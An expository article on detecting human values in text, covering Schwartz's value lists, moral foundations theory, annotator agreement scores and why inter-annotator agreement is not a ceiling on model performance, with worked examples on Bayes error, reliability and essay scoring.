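# Learning human values from text and the limits set by annotator disagreement

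## Values in text, annotators and agreement scores

Value detection is a task in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling human language. Researchers ask annotators (some papers call them raters or coders) to label a set of texts with the human values each one expresses, such as security, fairness or tradition. They then train a machine learning system on these labels so that it can label new texts. Annotators often disagree about values, and many researchers believe that this disagreement limits how accurate the system can become.

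In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked annotators which values posts on X express. One post read "Not every disability is visible!" All the annotators found that it strongly expresses universal concern, meaning a commitment to equality and justice for everybody, and none found that it expresses tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a strong reminder to be humble about what one can conclude from another person's appearance, and others saw much less humility in it. Epstein and colleagues regard both readings as valid.

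The annotators judged value expression, which is the extent to which a text conveys, in a reader's judgment, that something is important in life. Most of the difficulty comes from relying on a reader's judgment, because the humility label can only be checked against the judgments of more readers.

### The lists annotators work from

An annotator needs a list of values to choose from, and most projects borrow one from psychology. The more detailed of the two common lists comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In 1992 he defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide the life of a person or group, and he named ten. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same range of values into nineteen.

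| Original value | What it aims at | Refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (public image) |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
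| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Keeping up customs and religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The values form a circle in which neighbours share a motive and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Defying authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. Schwartz (2022) describes two main oppositions, between openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and between self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

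The borders between the values are drawn for convenience. In 1992 Schwartz called his own partition of the circle "arbitrary", and the 2012 paper repeats a comparison with the colour wheel, where one hue shades into the next. Annotators using a codebook must nevertheless treat the values as separate categories. Humility is especially hard to place. Schwartz and colleagues separated it from tradition because answers to questionnaire items about being modest and accepting one's lot did not follow the same pattern as answers to items about customs and religion. They then placed it on the border between self-transcendence and conservation, since a person may renounce self-interest out of concern for others or out of compliance. They also defined it more narrowly than the everyday word, as recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things. A reader who follows that definition has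 little reason to find humility in the disability post, but would have more if they thought of humble people in general.

The support for the list comes from questionnaires. In the 2012 study, 6,059 people in ten countries rated how similar they were to people described in 57 short portraits, and statistical analysis of their answers distinguished the nineteen values. This is decent evidence about how people's own priorities relate to one another, but it doesn't show whether readers can distinguish the same nineteen values in someone else's sentence.

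The other common list comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues to explain why moral codes across cultures share themes. It proposes a handful of innate intuitions, called foundations, on which each culture builds. Care is the dislike of others' suffering, fairness is concern for justice and reciprocity, loyalty is standing by one's group, and authority is respect for leaders and traditions. Purity grows out of disgust and covers sanctity and degradation. In 2023 the theory's proponents split fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they have earned), so newer datasets may have six foundations. Annotators usually mark a foundation whether a text upholds it or describes its violation, which is why many datasets use double names such as care/harm. The theory doesn't arrange the foundations in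 a circle, and it covers only moral judgement, so it leaves out values such as hedonism and achievement.

### Four things "learning values" can mean

Recognising a value that a text expresses is the task described so far. A system reads the disability post and outputs "universal concern".

Inferring an author's own values is a different task, because the correct answer depends on the author, not on readers. A post supporting equality may come from someone who cares deeply about it or from someone paid to run a charity's account. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2023 project in which Van Der Meer and others trained a model on labelled texts, ran it over 11.4 million Reddit comments from 19,000 users and built value profiles of individual users. A proper check of these profiles would compare them with the users' own answers to a values questionnaire.

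A system can also predict whether people would call an act good, bad or acceptable, as the model Delphi does. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, compared Delphi's verdicts with lists of the values at stake in each situation. Delphi labelled "giving a man a fish" as good. The list for that act had compassion in favour and self-reliance against, a conflict that the one-word verdict doesn't show.

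A system that can label values correctly may still not act on them. Suppose a town uses an AI system to sort applications for disabled parking permits. The system might label the post about invisible disabilities perfectly and still turn down applicants who look healthy in their photographs. Sorensen and colleagues hope that modelling values is a step towards automated decision-makers that act in accordance with them. Calling it "a step" seems suitably modest, since a labelling score doesn't measure conduct.

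Most of the research on annotator disagreement concerns recognition. People sometimes quote its results as if they were about one of the other three.

### From codebook to test score

Projects that detect values in text follow much the same pipeline. One example is Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023*, a public competition in which teams trained systems to find values in short arguments.

The organisers begin with a codebook, which defines each label. Touché uses Schwartz's nineteen values plus a category for objectivity, each with a one-line gloss and typical arguments. Humility covers arguments against arrogance and bragging, but also arguments for accepting one's fate. The organisers must also decide what counts as expressing a value. A sentence about a burglary, for example, concerns security but describes its loss. GESIS's *Human Value Classification with pyvalues* (2026), a tutorial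 from a German social science institute, covers classifiers that give separate scores for a value "attained" and a value "constrained", while simpler ones give a single score for both. The tutorial also has users split documents into sentences first, because values tend to appear at the scale of a sentence or phrase.

Annotators then label the texts, often with a 1 or a 0 for each value, though some projects use a rating scale. One argument in Touché's data is that schools should allow prayer if the student wants to pray and it does not interfere with classes. It has a 1 for tradition, universal concern and both kinds of self-direction, and a 0 for the other sixteen categories. A single sentence can evidently appeal to both tradition and self-direction, even though Schwartz places them on opposite sides of his circle and holds that a single act can hardly pursue both.

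Each text is usually read by several annotators, but seldom by all of them. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) uses the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators labelled for moral foundations. Each tweet has between three and four annotations on average, and a small number of the annotators covered most of the corpus. Agreement in a dataset like this can therefore mean agreement between only a few people.

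Researchers then aggregate the annotations into one label per text by majority vote, averaging or discussion. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes how this label then serves as the "ground truth". With three annotators, a majority vote produces the same label whether the count is three to nil or two to one. The disability post would enter the data as 0 for tradition, and as 0 or 1 for humility depending on who was on the panel.

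Finally, the researchers divide the labelled texts into three files. They fit the model to the training file, compare versions of it on the validation file, and score the finished model on the test file, which the model has not seen. The target is what they score the model's output against. Here it is an aggregated label, but it could also be one annotator's labels or the whole spread of annotators' labels, and what a score means depends heavily on this choice.

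### Agreement, chance and F1

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same text the same label, or how far that rate exceeds chance. The common scores can differ widely on the same data.

Two annotators go through 100 sentences looking for humility. They mark the same 5 sentences. Each also marks 5 that the other leaves blank, and both leave the other 85 blank.

**Percent agreement** is the share of sentences on which the two annotators gave the same answer, here 5 + 85 out of 100, or 90%. The figure is high partly because each annotator marked only 10 sentences. Two people who each marked 10 sentences at random would also leave most of the same sentences blank.

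**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

By chance, both would mark a sentence with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would leave it blank with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so $p_e$ = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, a bit less than halfway from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1). A related score, Fleiss' kappa, measures agreement among more than two annotators.

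**Krippendorff's alpha** is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the sentences. Here alpha is 1 − 0.100/0.181 = 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Researchers like alpha because it works with any number of annotators and with missing annotations, and because on a rating scale it can count a 5 against a 6 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 6.

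**F1** is usually used to score systems, but it can also compare two annotators, with the first annotator's labels as the target and the second's as the predictions. Precision is the share of the second annotator's marks that match the target (5 of 10), and recall is the share of the target's marks that the second annotator also made (5 of 10). F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.50 here. The 85 sentences that neither annotator marked do not affect it. When there are many values, researchers often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each value, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.

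F1 scores for different values are hard to compare because F1 depends partly on how common each value is. The results table for Touché includes a baseline that assigns every value to every argument. It scores 0.54 on universal concern and 0.03 on hedonism. Its recall is always perfect, and its precision is the share of arguments that carry the label, which works out at roughly 37% for universal concern and 1.5% for hedonism. An F1 of 0.50 would be worse than the baseline for universal concern but a strong result for hedonism.

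### Why rare values get low kappas

Most values are absent from most texts. *Learning Moral Diversity* reports that annotators of the Twitter corpus marked care in about 20% of annotations and purity in about 9%. *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017) describes an earlier set of 4,191 tweets about Hurricane Sandy, of which 1,802 touch on care or harm and 159 on purity or degradation.

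Rarity does odd things to kappa. Each row below describes two annotators and 100 sentences, with the same 90% agreement throughout.

| Case | Both mark | Only one marks | Neither marks | Agreement | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common value | 45 | 5 + 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Rare value (the case above) | 5 | 5 + 5 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Rare value, no overlap | 0 | 5 + 5 | 90 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.00 |

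The annotators disagree on ten sentences in every row, but the agreement expected by chance is 50% in the top row and over 90% in the bottom one. Kappa is also sensitive to single labels when a value is rare. If the second annotator in the middle row had marked one more of the sentences that the first one marked, kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.52.

Some projects respond by reporting an adjusted score. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) reports mostly low values of Fleiss' kappa, attributes them to the scarcity of positive cases, and adds a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is $2p_o - 1$, which is percent agreement on a different scale. It equals 0.80 in all three rows of the table, including the row where the annotators never marked the same sentence. PABAK is fine alongside kappa, but on its own it would hide this failure to agree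 on positive cases.

*Value Kaleidoscope* provides a starker, real example than the invented one. Sorensen and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties at stake in some 31,000 everyday situations, creating a dataset named ValuePrism. Three annotators then judged whether each of 698 such items was relevant to its situation. Any two annotators agreed 90% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.07. When annotators judged whether the system had correctly said that a value supports or opposes the act, they agreed slightly less often (86%), but kappa was far higher, at 0.35.

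The low kappa mostly reflects how unevenly the two labels were split. A kappa of 0.07 with 90% agreement implies chance agreement of about 89.5%, which happens when one label makes up around 94% of the total. That label was almost certainly "relevant", because GPT-4 had proposed those items for those situations. Kappa would be just as low if "not relevant" were the common label instead.

Sorensen and colleagues attribute similarly low kappas elsewhere in their study to skewed data, and that explanation is partly right. But 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.07 also imply that when one annotator called an item irrelevant, another agreed only about one time in eight. The annotators shared a general impression that the lists were good but agreed very little about which entries were bad. The 90% is therefore useful for judging whether the dataset is mostly sensible, while the 0.07 is a concern for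 anyone who wants to train a system to remove the bad entries.

The same caution applies when comparing agreement across values. *Learning Moral Diversity* reports noticeably lower agreement on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness, and suggests that the first three are more subjective. That may be true, but they are also the three rarest foundations in the corpus, and a chance-corrected score would tend to be lower for them even if annotators made mistakes at the same rate on all five.

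### The claim that agreement is a ceiling

*Consistency is Key* (2023) describes inter-annotator agreement as the standard sign of a dataset's quality and, often, as an upper bound on how well a model can perform. Students in a 2017 lecture at Georgetown learned that the agreement rate can be seen as a "human ceiling" on a system's accuracy, and a 2023 lecture at UMass introduced the same idea as "the conventional view".

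In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) dispute the claim in its most exact form, that a system's predictions cannot agree with an annotator more than two annotators agree with each other. The claim is intuitive because people define what counts as humility in a sentence. If two careful readers agree on half of the sentences they mark, it is hard to see how a machine could agree with either of them more often.

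Stated loosely, though, the claim is ambiguous about both the score and the target. In the worked example, the ceiling would be 90%, 0.44 or 0.50, depending on the score. The Georgetown version concerns accuracy on a dataset, whose labels may be aggregated from several people, while Richie and colleagues discuss agreement with a single annotator. A limit on one need not be a limit on the other.

The answer matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with what people value. Epstein and colleagues, for example, want to measure values in posts partly so that platforms can rank feeds by them. If the claim is true, low agreement about humility means that more data or computing power cannot produce a detector that matches people better than they match each other, and every system that relies on the detector has the same limit. Developers could reasonably stop improving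 a model once it reached the level of human agreement. If the claim is false, a model at that level may still have a lot left to learn, and its developers have to decide which readers it should match when readers disagree.

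## What disagreement implies in theory for the best possible score

For a yes-or-no label, a few lines of algebra show that a system can agree with either of two annotators more often than they agree with each other.

Suppose that a share $p$ of the people who might label a text would say that it expresses humility, and that researchers pick their annotators at random from these people. Two annotators agree if both say yes or both say no, which has probability

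$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

A model gives one fixed answer for the text. Its best answer is the one most people would give, which matches a randomly picked annotator with probability $m = \max(p, 1-p)$. Two randomly picked annotators agree with probability $m \cdot m + (1-m)(1-m)$. This is a weighted average of $m$ and $1-m$, so it can't exceed $m$, the larger of the two. The best answer therefore matches an annotator at least as often as a second annotator does.

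If a share $p$ = 0.8 of annotators choose the majority answer to a question with two options, two random annotators agree 68% of the time, while a model that always gives the majority answer matches a random annotator 80% of the time. The model scores higher because it never gives the minority answer, which the second annotator gives one time in five.

If the target is instead the majority vote of three annotators, the common answer wins when all three give it (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). The best answer therefore matches the vote 89.6% of the time, or 94.2% with five annotators.

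| Share giving the commoner answer | Two annotators agree | Best answer matches one annotator | Best answer matches majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each column still has a maximum possible score, which depends on the target. The error of the best possible classifier is called the *Bayes error*, a standard quantity that *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) defines and tries to estimate. When the target is one random annotator's label, the Bayes error for a text is $1 - \max(p, 1-p)$, and the Bayes error for a dataset is the average over its texts.

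Cover and Hart related the Bayes error to the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training text. With unlimited data, that text is practically identical to the new one, so copying its label amounts to asking a second annotator. At $p$ = 0.8, this classifier would be right 68% of the time. Human agreement is therefore the score that this simple method would eventually reach, and better methods can beat it.

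The agreement rate for a whole dataset doesn't determine the ceiling either. If annotators split 80 to 20 on every text, average agreement is 68% and the ceiling against one annotator is 80%. Average agreement is also 68% if annotators are unanimous on 36% of the texts and evenly split on the rest, but the best model would score only 36% + 32% = 68%, the same as a human. For any other mixture with 68% agreement, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%.

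Human agreement can also be the ceiling for a model's accuracy without being the ceiling for its F1, the score that value-detection projects usually report. Take the earlier example of two annotators who each marked 10 of 100 sentences for humility, 5 of them the same, for 90% agreement, a kappa of 0.44 and an F1 of 0.50. One way to get these counts is for 20 sentences to be borderline, each with an even chance of being marked by any annotator, while nobody marks the other 80. No model could then expect to beat 90% accuracy against one annotator, because it would get half of the borderline sentences wrong on average. But a model that marked all 20 would find everything the annotator marked, with a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 0.67 and a kappa of 0.62, both higher than the scores between the two annotators.

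### The error reading and the viewpoint reading

The algebra holds whatever the reason for the disagreement, but how a developer should respond depends on that reason. The same 68% has two quite different interpretations.

On the error reading, each text has a true label, and each annotator gets it wrong 20% of the time through haste, tiredness or a misread codebook. Two annotators agree 68% of the time, because both are right on 64% of texts and both are wrong on 4%. A model that always found the true label would score only 80% against one annotator and 89.6% against a majority of three. It would lose the remaining points to errors in the test labels. More annotators per text would remove nearly all of these errors, because the majority of a large panel would nearly always be right.

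On the viewpoint reading, 80% of people consistently see humility in the text, 20% consistently don't, and neither group is mistaken. Hiring more annotators makes the majority label more stable, but that label still leaves out the minority's view. A model that gives one answer per text can match at most 80% of readers' judgments. A model that also takes the reader's identity as input could give each reader's own answer and reach 100%.

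That 100% assumes that people never change their answers. In practice, intra-annotator consistency limits how well a model can predict an individual's labels, because no amount of knowledge about a person can reliably predict a label they would change from one day to the next. The earlier algebra applies, with one person's repeated judgments in place of different people's. If someone repeats their own labels 90% of the time, the best possible model would match a new label from them between 90% and about 95% of the time.

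A single round of labels on a single text can't show whether disagreement comes from error or from differing viewpoints, because both predict about four yeses for every no. To tell them apart, researchers need to have the same people label the texts twice, or follow the same annotators across many texts. If viewpoints cause the disagreement, the same people should keep dissenting on similar texts, whereas errors should be scattered randomly among annotators. A dataset with three anonymous labels per text has neither repeat labels nor a way to follow annotators across texts.

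Most real datasets probably contain both differences in viewpoint and careless errors. Epstein and colleagues interpreted the disagreement about humility in the disability post as a difference in viewpoint, but some annotators in any study will also have clicked the wrong box. Removing annotators who often disagree with the rest improves the labels if those people are careless, but deletes a minority's judgment if they aren't.

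### Graded ratings and reliability

For ratings on a scale, the usual tool is classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires. It treats each rating as a true score plus an error:

$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $T_i$ is the true score of text $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the error of rater $j$. The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score and to one another. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, defines the true score as the expected rating over a whole population of raters. A text's true score for humility is then the average rating that readers would give it, and the model does not establish whether that average is right.

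*Reliability* is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from true scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Two raters have only the true score in common, so their ratings correlate at $\rho$. An ideal model that outputs the true score correlates with a rater at

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T \sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}} = \sqrt{\rho}.$$

The square root appears because only the rater's scores contain error, not the ideal model's. For any reliability between 0 and 1, the square root is larger than the reliability itself, so the ideal model correlates more strongly with a rater than another rater does.

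Suppose that single ratings have a reliability of 0.25, with a true-score variance of 1 and an error variance of 3. Two raters correlate at 0.25, and the ideal model reaches 0.50 against one rater. If the target is the mean of four raters, their errors partly cancel and the error variance falls from 3 to 3/4. The reliability of the mean is 1/(1 + 0.75) = 0.57, and the ideal model reaches $\sqrt{0.57}$ = 0.76. The general rule for the reliability of a mean of $k$ ratings is the Spearman-Brown formula:

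$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

A published reliability may be for a single rater or for the mean of several, and the two are easy to confuse. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on computer representations of meaning, distinguishes the intraclass correlation ICC(1,1), which is the expected correlation between two single raters, from ICC(1,n), which is the reliability of the mean of n raters. With eight ratings per item, its reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.84 imply ceilings of about 0.85 to 0.92.

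Collecting more ratings per item can greatly raise a low ceiling. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph. Single ratings had a reliability of about 0.14. The highest correlation a model could reach was estimated at roughly 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. With the number of ratings actually collected, the ceiling was 0.74, and the model's correlation with people was 0.26. Noisy ratings explain the gap between 0.74 and 1, but the larger gap between 0.26 and 0.74 was due to the model.

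The formulas above assume that raters disagree equally about every item, but some texts divide readers more than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) therefore estimates the error in each item's mean separately. The method divides the variance among an item's ratings by the number of ratings, then averages the result over all items. Subtracting this average from the variance of the item means leaves the variance that a perfect predictor could explain. The ceiling is the square root of that explainable variance divided by the variance of the item means.

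The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two similar panels, so Cumlin checked it by splitting raters into halves. For film ratings, the predicted and measured correlations were both 0.73. The worst match was on a set of speech recordings, where the prediction was 0.26 and the measured correlation was 0.30. The method needs at least three ratings per item and, Cumlin suggests, at least 50 items.

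Estimating the best possible score can change how a poor result is explained. Cumlin examined a model that predicts how listeners rate recordings. Its correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on clean recordings. The estimated best possible correlation was also lower on clean recordings, at 0.82 compared with 0.95 overall, so part of the model's apparent weakness there came from the ratings.

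### Two ceilings for essay scoring

Uto derived upper limits on performance in automated essay scoring, where the usual target is the mean or sum of two human scores. Researchers usually measure performance with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. They have often treated the kappa between the two humans as the highest a machine could achieve.

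The *theoretical ceiling* is the score of a model that predicts every true score perfectly. It is approximately $\sqrt{\rho_Y}$, where $\rho_Y$ is the reliability of the target. The *human-like ceiling* is the score of a model whose errors are as large as one human rater's. It is approximately $\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_Y}$, where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one rater. In the earlier example, where single-rater reliability is 0.25 and the target combines four raters, the human-like ceiling is 0.38. This is higher than the correlation of 0.25 between two individual raters and lower than the theoretical ceiling of 0.76.

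This order holds in general under Uto's assumptions. Averaging can't make ratings less reliable, so $\rho_1 \le \rho_Y$, and therefore $\rho_1 \le \sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_Y} \le \sqrt{\rho_Y}$. Agreement between two humans is at most about $\rho_1$, and it is lower still if one is systematically harsher than the other. Human agreement therefore understates both ceilings, and by more when the raters are noisier.

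Uto confirmed the order in simulations and on two collections of real essays. ASAP has eight sets of student essays, and ELLIPSE has essays by English learners, scored on six traits such as grammar and cohesion. The figures below are averages.

| Quadratic weighted kappa | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Between two humans | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.93 | 0.82 |
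| Standard model built on BERT, a 2018 language model | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Stronger published model | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The stronger models' developers prepared the data somewhat differently, so those figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, a team working on ELLIPSE that stopped improving its system once it matched human agreement would have stopped at 0.50, when a score of about 0.82 was attainable.

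A large panel widens the gap between a single rater and the theoretical maximum. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used recordings of English learners that about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. Two raters correlated at 0.39 on average, and one rater correlated with the consensus at 0.62. The theoretical maximum against the consensus was 0.99, because individual errors largely cancel in a mean of 80 ratings. Uehara's system combined measurements of pausing and speech rate with a language model's judgment, without fitting anything to the human scores. It correlated with the consensus at 0.82, higher than 81% of the raters.

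Some papers use "ceiling" or "upper bound" for a typical human rater's score, which a good model can exceed. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) estimated an upper bound for several datasets by comparing single raters with aggregated labels, typically from three people. On ratings of generated recipes, the bound was 0.65 and the language model GPT-4o scored 0.78, which only means that GPT-4o tracked the aggregate better than a typical rater did.

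Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report both kinds of ceiling for a task close to value expression. Raters judged how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given physical attribute, such as a chiselled jawline. The human-like level is each rater's correlation with the mean of all the others, and the theoretical ceiling is the square root of the mean rating's reliability. Raters were least consistent about non-binary people, but the language models did worst on men, so noisy human ratings can't explain that weakness.

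A model's predictions can be noisy too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten instances of each model that rates how authentic an image looks, and measured the correlation between the instances' predictions. It then lowered the ceiling to $\sqrt{r_{\text{human}} \cdot r_{\text{model}}}$, the same formula as for a human-like model. This lower ceiling describes what a particular training method is likely to achieve, whereas $\sqrt{\rho}$ is a limit on every model.

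### Accuracy against a true label nobody has seen

If disagreement reflects annotator error, researchers will want to know how often a model is right, not just how often it matches fallible people. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) showed that they can bound how often a model is right without seeing the true labels.

Xu and colleagues first bound the accuracy of the human annotators. If two annotators are each right with probability $a$, independently of each other, both are right with probability $a^2$. They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least $a^2$, and $a$ is at most the square root of that rate. The bound also holds if annotators tend to be right on the same texts. For 68% agreement it gives 82.5%, slightly above the actual accuracy of 80% in the example. With many annotators, Xu and colleagues take the square root of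 the average agreement over all pairs.

A model's agreement with a reference label, such as a majority vote, is a lower bound on its accuracy if, when the reference is wrong, the model gives the true label at least as often as any particular wrong one. In those cases, the model gains undeserved credit when it repeats the reference's mistake and loses deserved credit when it gives the true label, so under this condition the gains can't exceed the losses. A model whose lower bound exceeds the upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy is more accurate than the average annotator. Xu and colleagues call such a model superhuman.

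Xu and colleagues checked the assumptions on pictures in which annotators had to name the most common colour or shape, where the right answer was known. An annotator was right about the colour 83.6% of the time, and 85.0% of the time when another annotator was right, as the theory requires. They then applied the bounds to published results:

| Task | Upper bound for average annotator | Best model's lower bound |
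|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence, two classes | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| Sentiment of a sentence, five classes | 0.660 | 0.591 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.879 | 0.919 |

The best models on the two-class sentiment task and the inference task also passed a stricter version of the human bound. Xu and colleagues accounted for the limited number of test sentences and had more than 99.9% confidence in the inference result but only 62% in the sentiment result, which used a much smaller test file.

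The theorem assumes that each text has a true label, which makes it awkward to apply to values. If a whole dataset consisted of texts like the earlier one, which a consistent 20% of readers see differently, a model that always sided with the majority would match a vote of three annotators 89.6% of the time. This exceeds the upper bound for the average annotator, which is 82.5%, or 88.7% in the stricter version, so with enough texts the model would qualify as superhuman. It would predict the majority's view better than a random reader does, but calling it more accurate about humility presupposes that the minority is wrong.

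Shared mistakes are a problem even where a true label exists. If all the annotators tend to miss sarcasm, a model trained on their labels will probably miss it too. The model then repeats the reference's mistakes more often than it corrects them, so its agreement with the reference overstates its accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of known true labels to test the assumptions. This is easy for pictures of coloured shapes, but a project labelling text for humility could only ask more readers or stipulate that an expert's labels are correct.

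### Why three annotators are too few to find the ceiling

All the formulas for yes-or-no labels need $p$, the share of the whole population that would say yes, but researchers usually have about three labels per text. The obvious estimate substitutes the observed share for $p$ and is badly biased.

A text with $p$ = 0.8 has a Bayes error of 20% against one annotator. Three annotators are unanimous with probability 0.52, and the text then appears to have no irreducible error. Otherwise they split two to one, and the error appears to be 33%. The average estimate is therefore 0.48 × 33% = 16%. For an evenly divided text, the estimate averages 25%, but the true error is 50%. Small panels are often unanimous by chance, so estimates based on them understate the irreducible error on average.

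Soft labels don't remove the difficulty, because even perfectly calibrated ones can give the wrong Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) covers methods that estimate this error by averaging the smaller of the two label shares across texts, after calibrating the shares so that texts with a 70% yes share are labeled yes 70% of the time. Suppose that the label of every text is certain and half the labels are yes. Assigning 50% to every text is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error is 50% and the true one is 0.

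Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured how much these problems matter in practice. The main dataset was GoEmotions, a collection of 57,828 short texts with labels for 27 emotions plus neutral and an average of 3.4 annotators per text. Inoshita separates three scoring protocols, because each has its own ceiling:

- **One random annotator.** The target is a single label from the population. The exact Bayes error is one minus the share of the most popular label, averaged over texts.
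- **The majority vote.** The target is the vote of the annotators who happened to label the text, which would vary with a different panel.
- **The soft label.** The target is the population's whole distribution of labels. The score is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when a model gives low probability to labels that people choose, and it can't fall below the entropy (the spread) of the human distribution.

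The main results use the random-annotator protocol. A public classifier made errors on 38.8% of labels when the emotions were grouped into seven classes. Inoshita asked what fraction of these errors was irreducible, meaning that no model could avoid them when predicting the same annotators' labels from the same texts.

The estimated ratio of the minimum possible error to the classifier's error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator. The simple estimate from observed shares gave about 0.52, and filtering out apparent annotation noise lowered this to 0.38. Methods that correct for small annotator panels gave between 0.90 and 1.03. At 0.38, most of the classifier's errors look avoidable, while at 0.90 it is nearly as good as a model can be. The true ratio cannot exceed 1, because the classifier would then be making fewer errors than the minimum. Inoshita treats an estimate above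 1 as a warning that the estimate is too high or that test labels have leaked into training, not as superhuman performance.

Inoshita claimed only what held under the most conservative estimator and across a range of settings, which was that at least about 33% of this classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible. The figure doesn't transfer to value detection, and it changes with the system because it is a share of one system's errors. GPT-4o-mini made errors on 52.6% of the same labels, but its conservative irreducible share was only 29% because more of its mistakes were avoidable.

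Separating noise from real differences in viewpoint is just as uncertain. Inoshita's noise filter assumes that each annotator sometimes ignores the text and picks a label at random. On an irony dataset, it lowered the estimated irreducible error from 20.6% to 13.9%, which suggests that much of the disagreement was carelessness. But on artificial data with as few annotators as GoEmotions, about three per text, the filter estimated a noise rate of 37.5% when the true rate was 21.2%. With so few annotators, it tends to count real differences in viewpoint as noise.

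Accuracy can be misleading for rare labels. In GoEmotions, grief had an irreducible error of 0.3%, but annotators used the label only about 0.3% of the time, so a classifier that never detected grief would come close to the best possible accuracy. The same would be true of a rare value such as hedonism. F1 would reveal the failure, but it depends on all the texts together, so averaging the limits for individual texts doesn't give its ceiling. Inoshita gives only a reference value for that ceiling.

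### What happens when the assumptions fail

The derivations assume independent errors and a fixed population of annotators. Annotators who confer before labelling break the independence assumption, and their agreement can rise to 100% without the texts becoming any clearer.

A slant that annotators share is harder to notice. Suppose that ratings of tradition come only from students at one university, who underrate religious language. Let the true scores in the wider population have a variance of 1, the students' shared slant a variance of 1, and their individual errors a variance of 2, with all three uncorrelated. Two students' ratings then correlate at 2/4 = 0.50, so the formula gives a ceiling of $\sqrt{0.50}$ = 0.71 against one student. A model that output the wider population's true scores would reach only 0.50, while one that had also learned the slant would reach 0.71.

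Uto likewise notes that in essay scoring, a model that predicts true scores may have a lower ceiling than the formula gives if raters share biases. In the example with student raters, averaging ratings from more students doesn't help, because they all share the bias. Worse, the model that copies their bias scores higher than the one that represents the wider population correctly.

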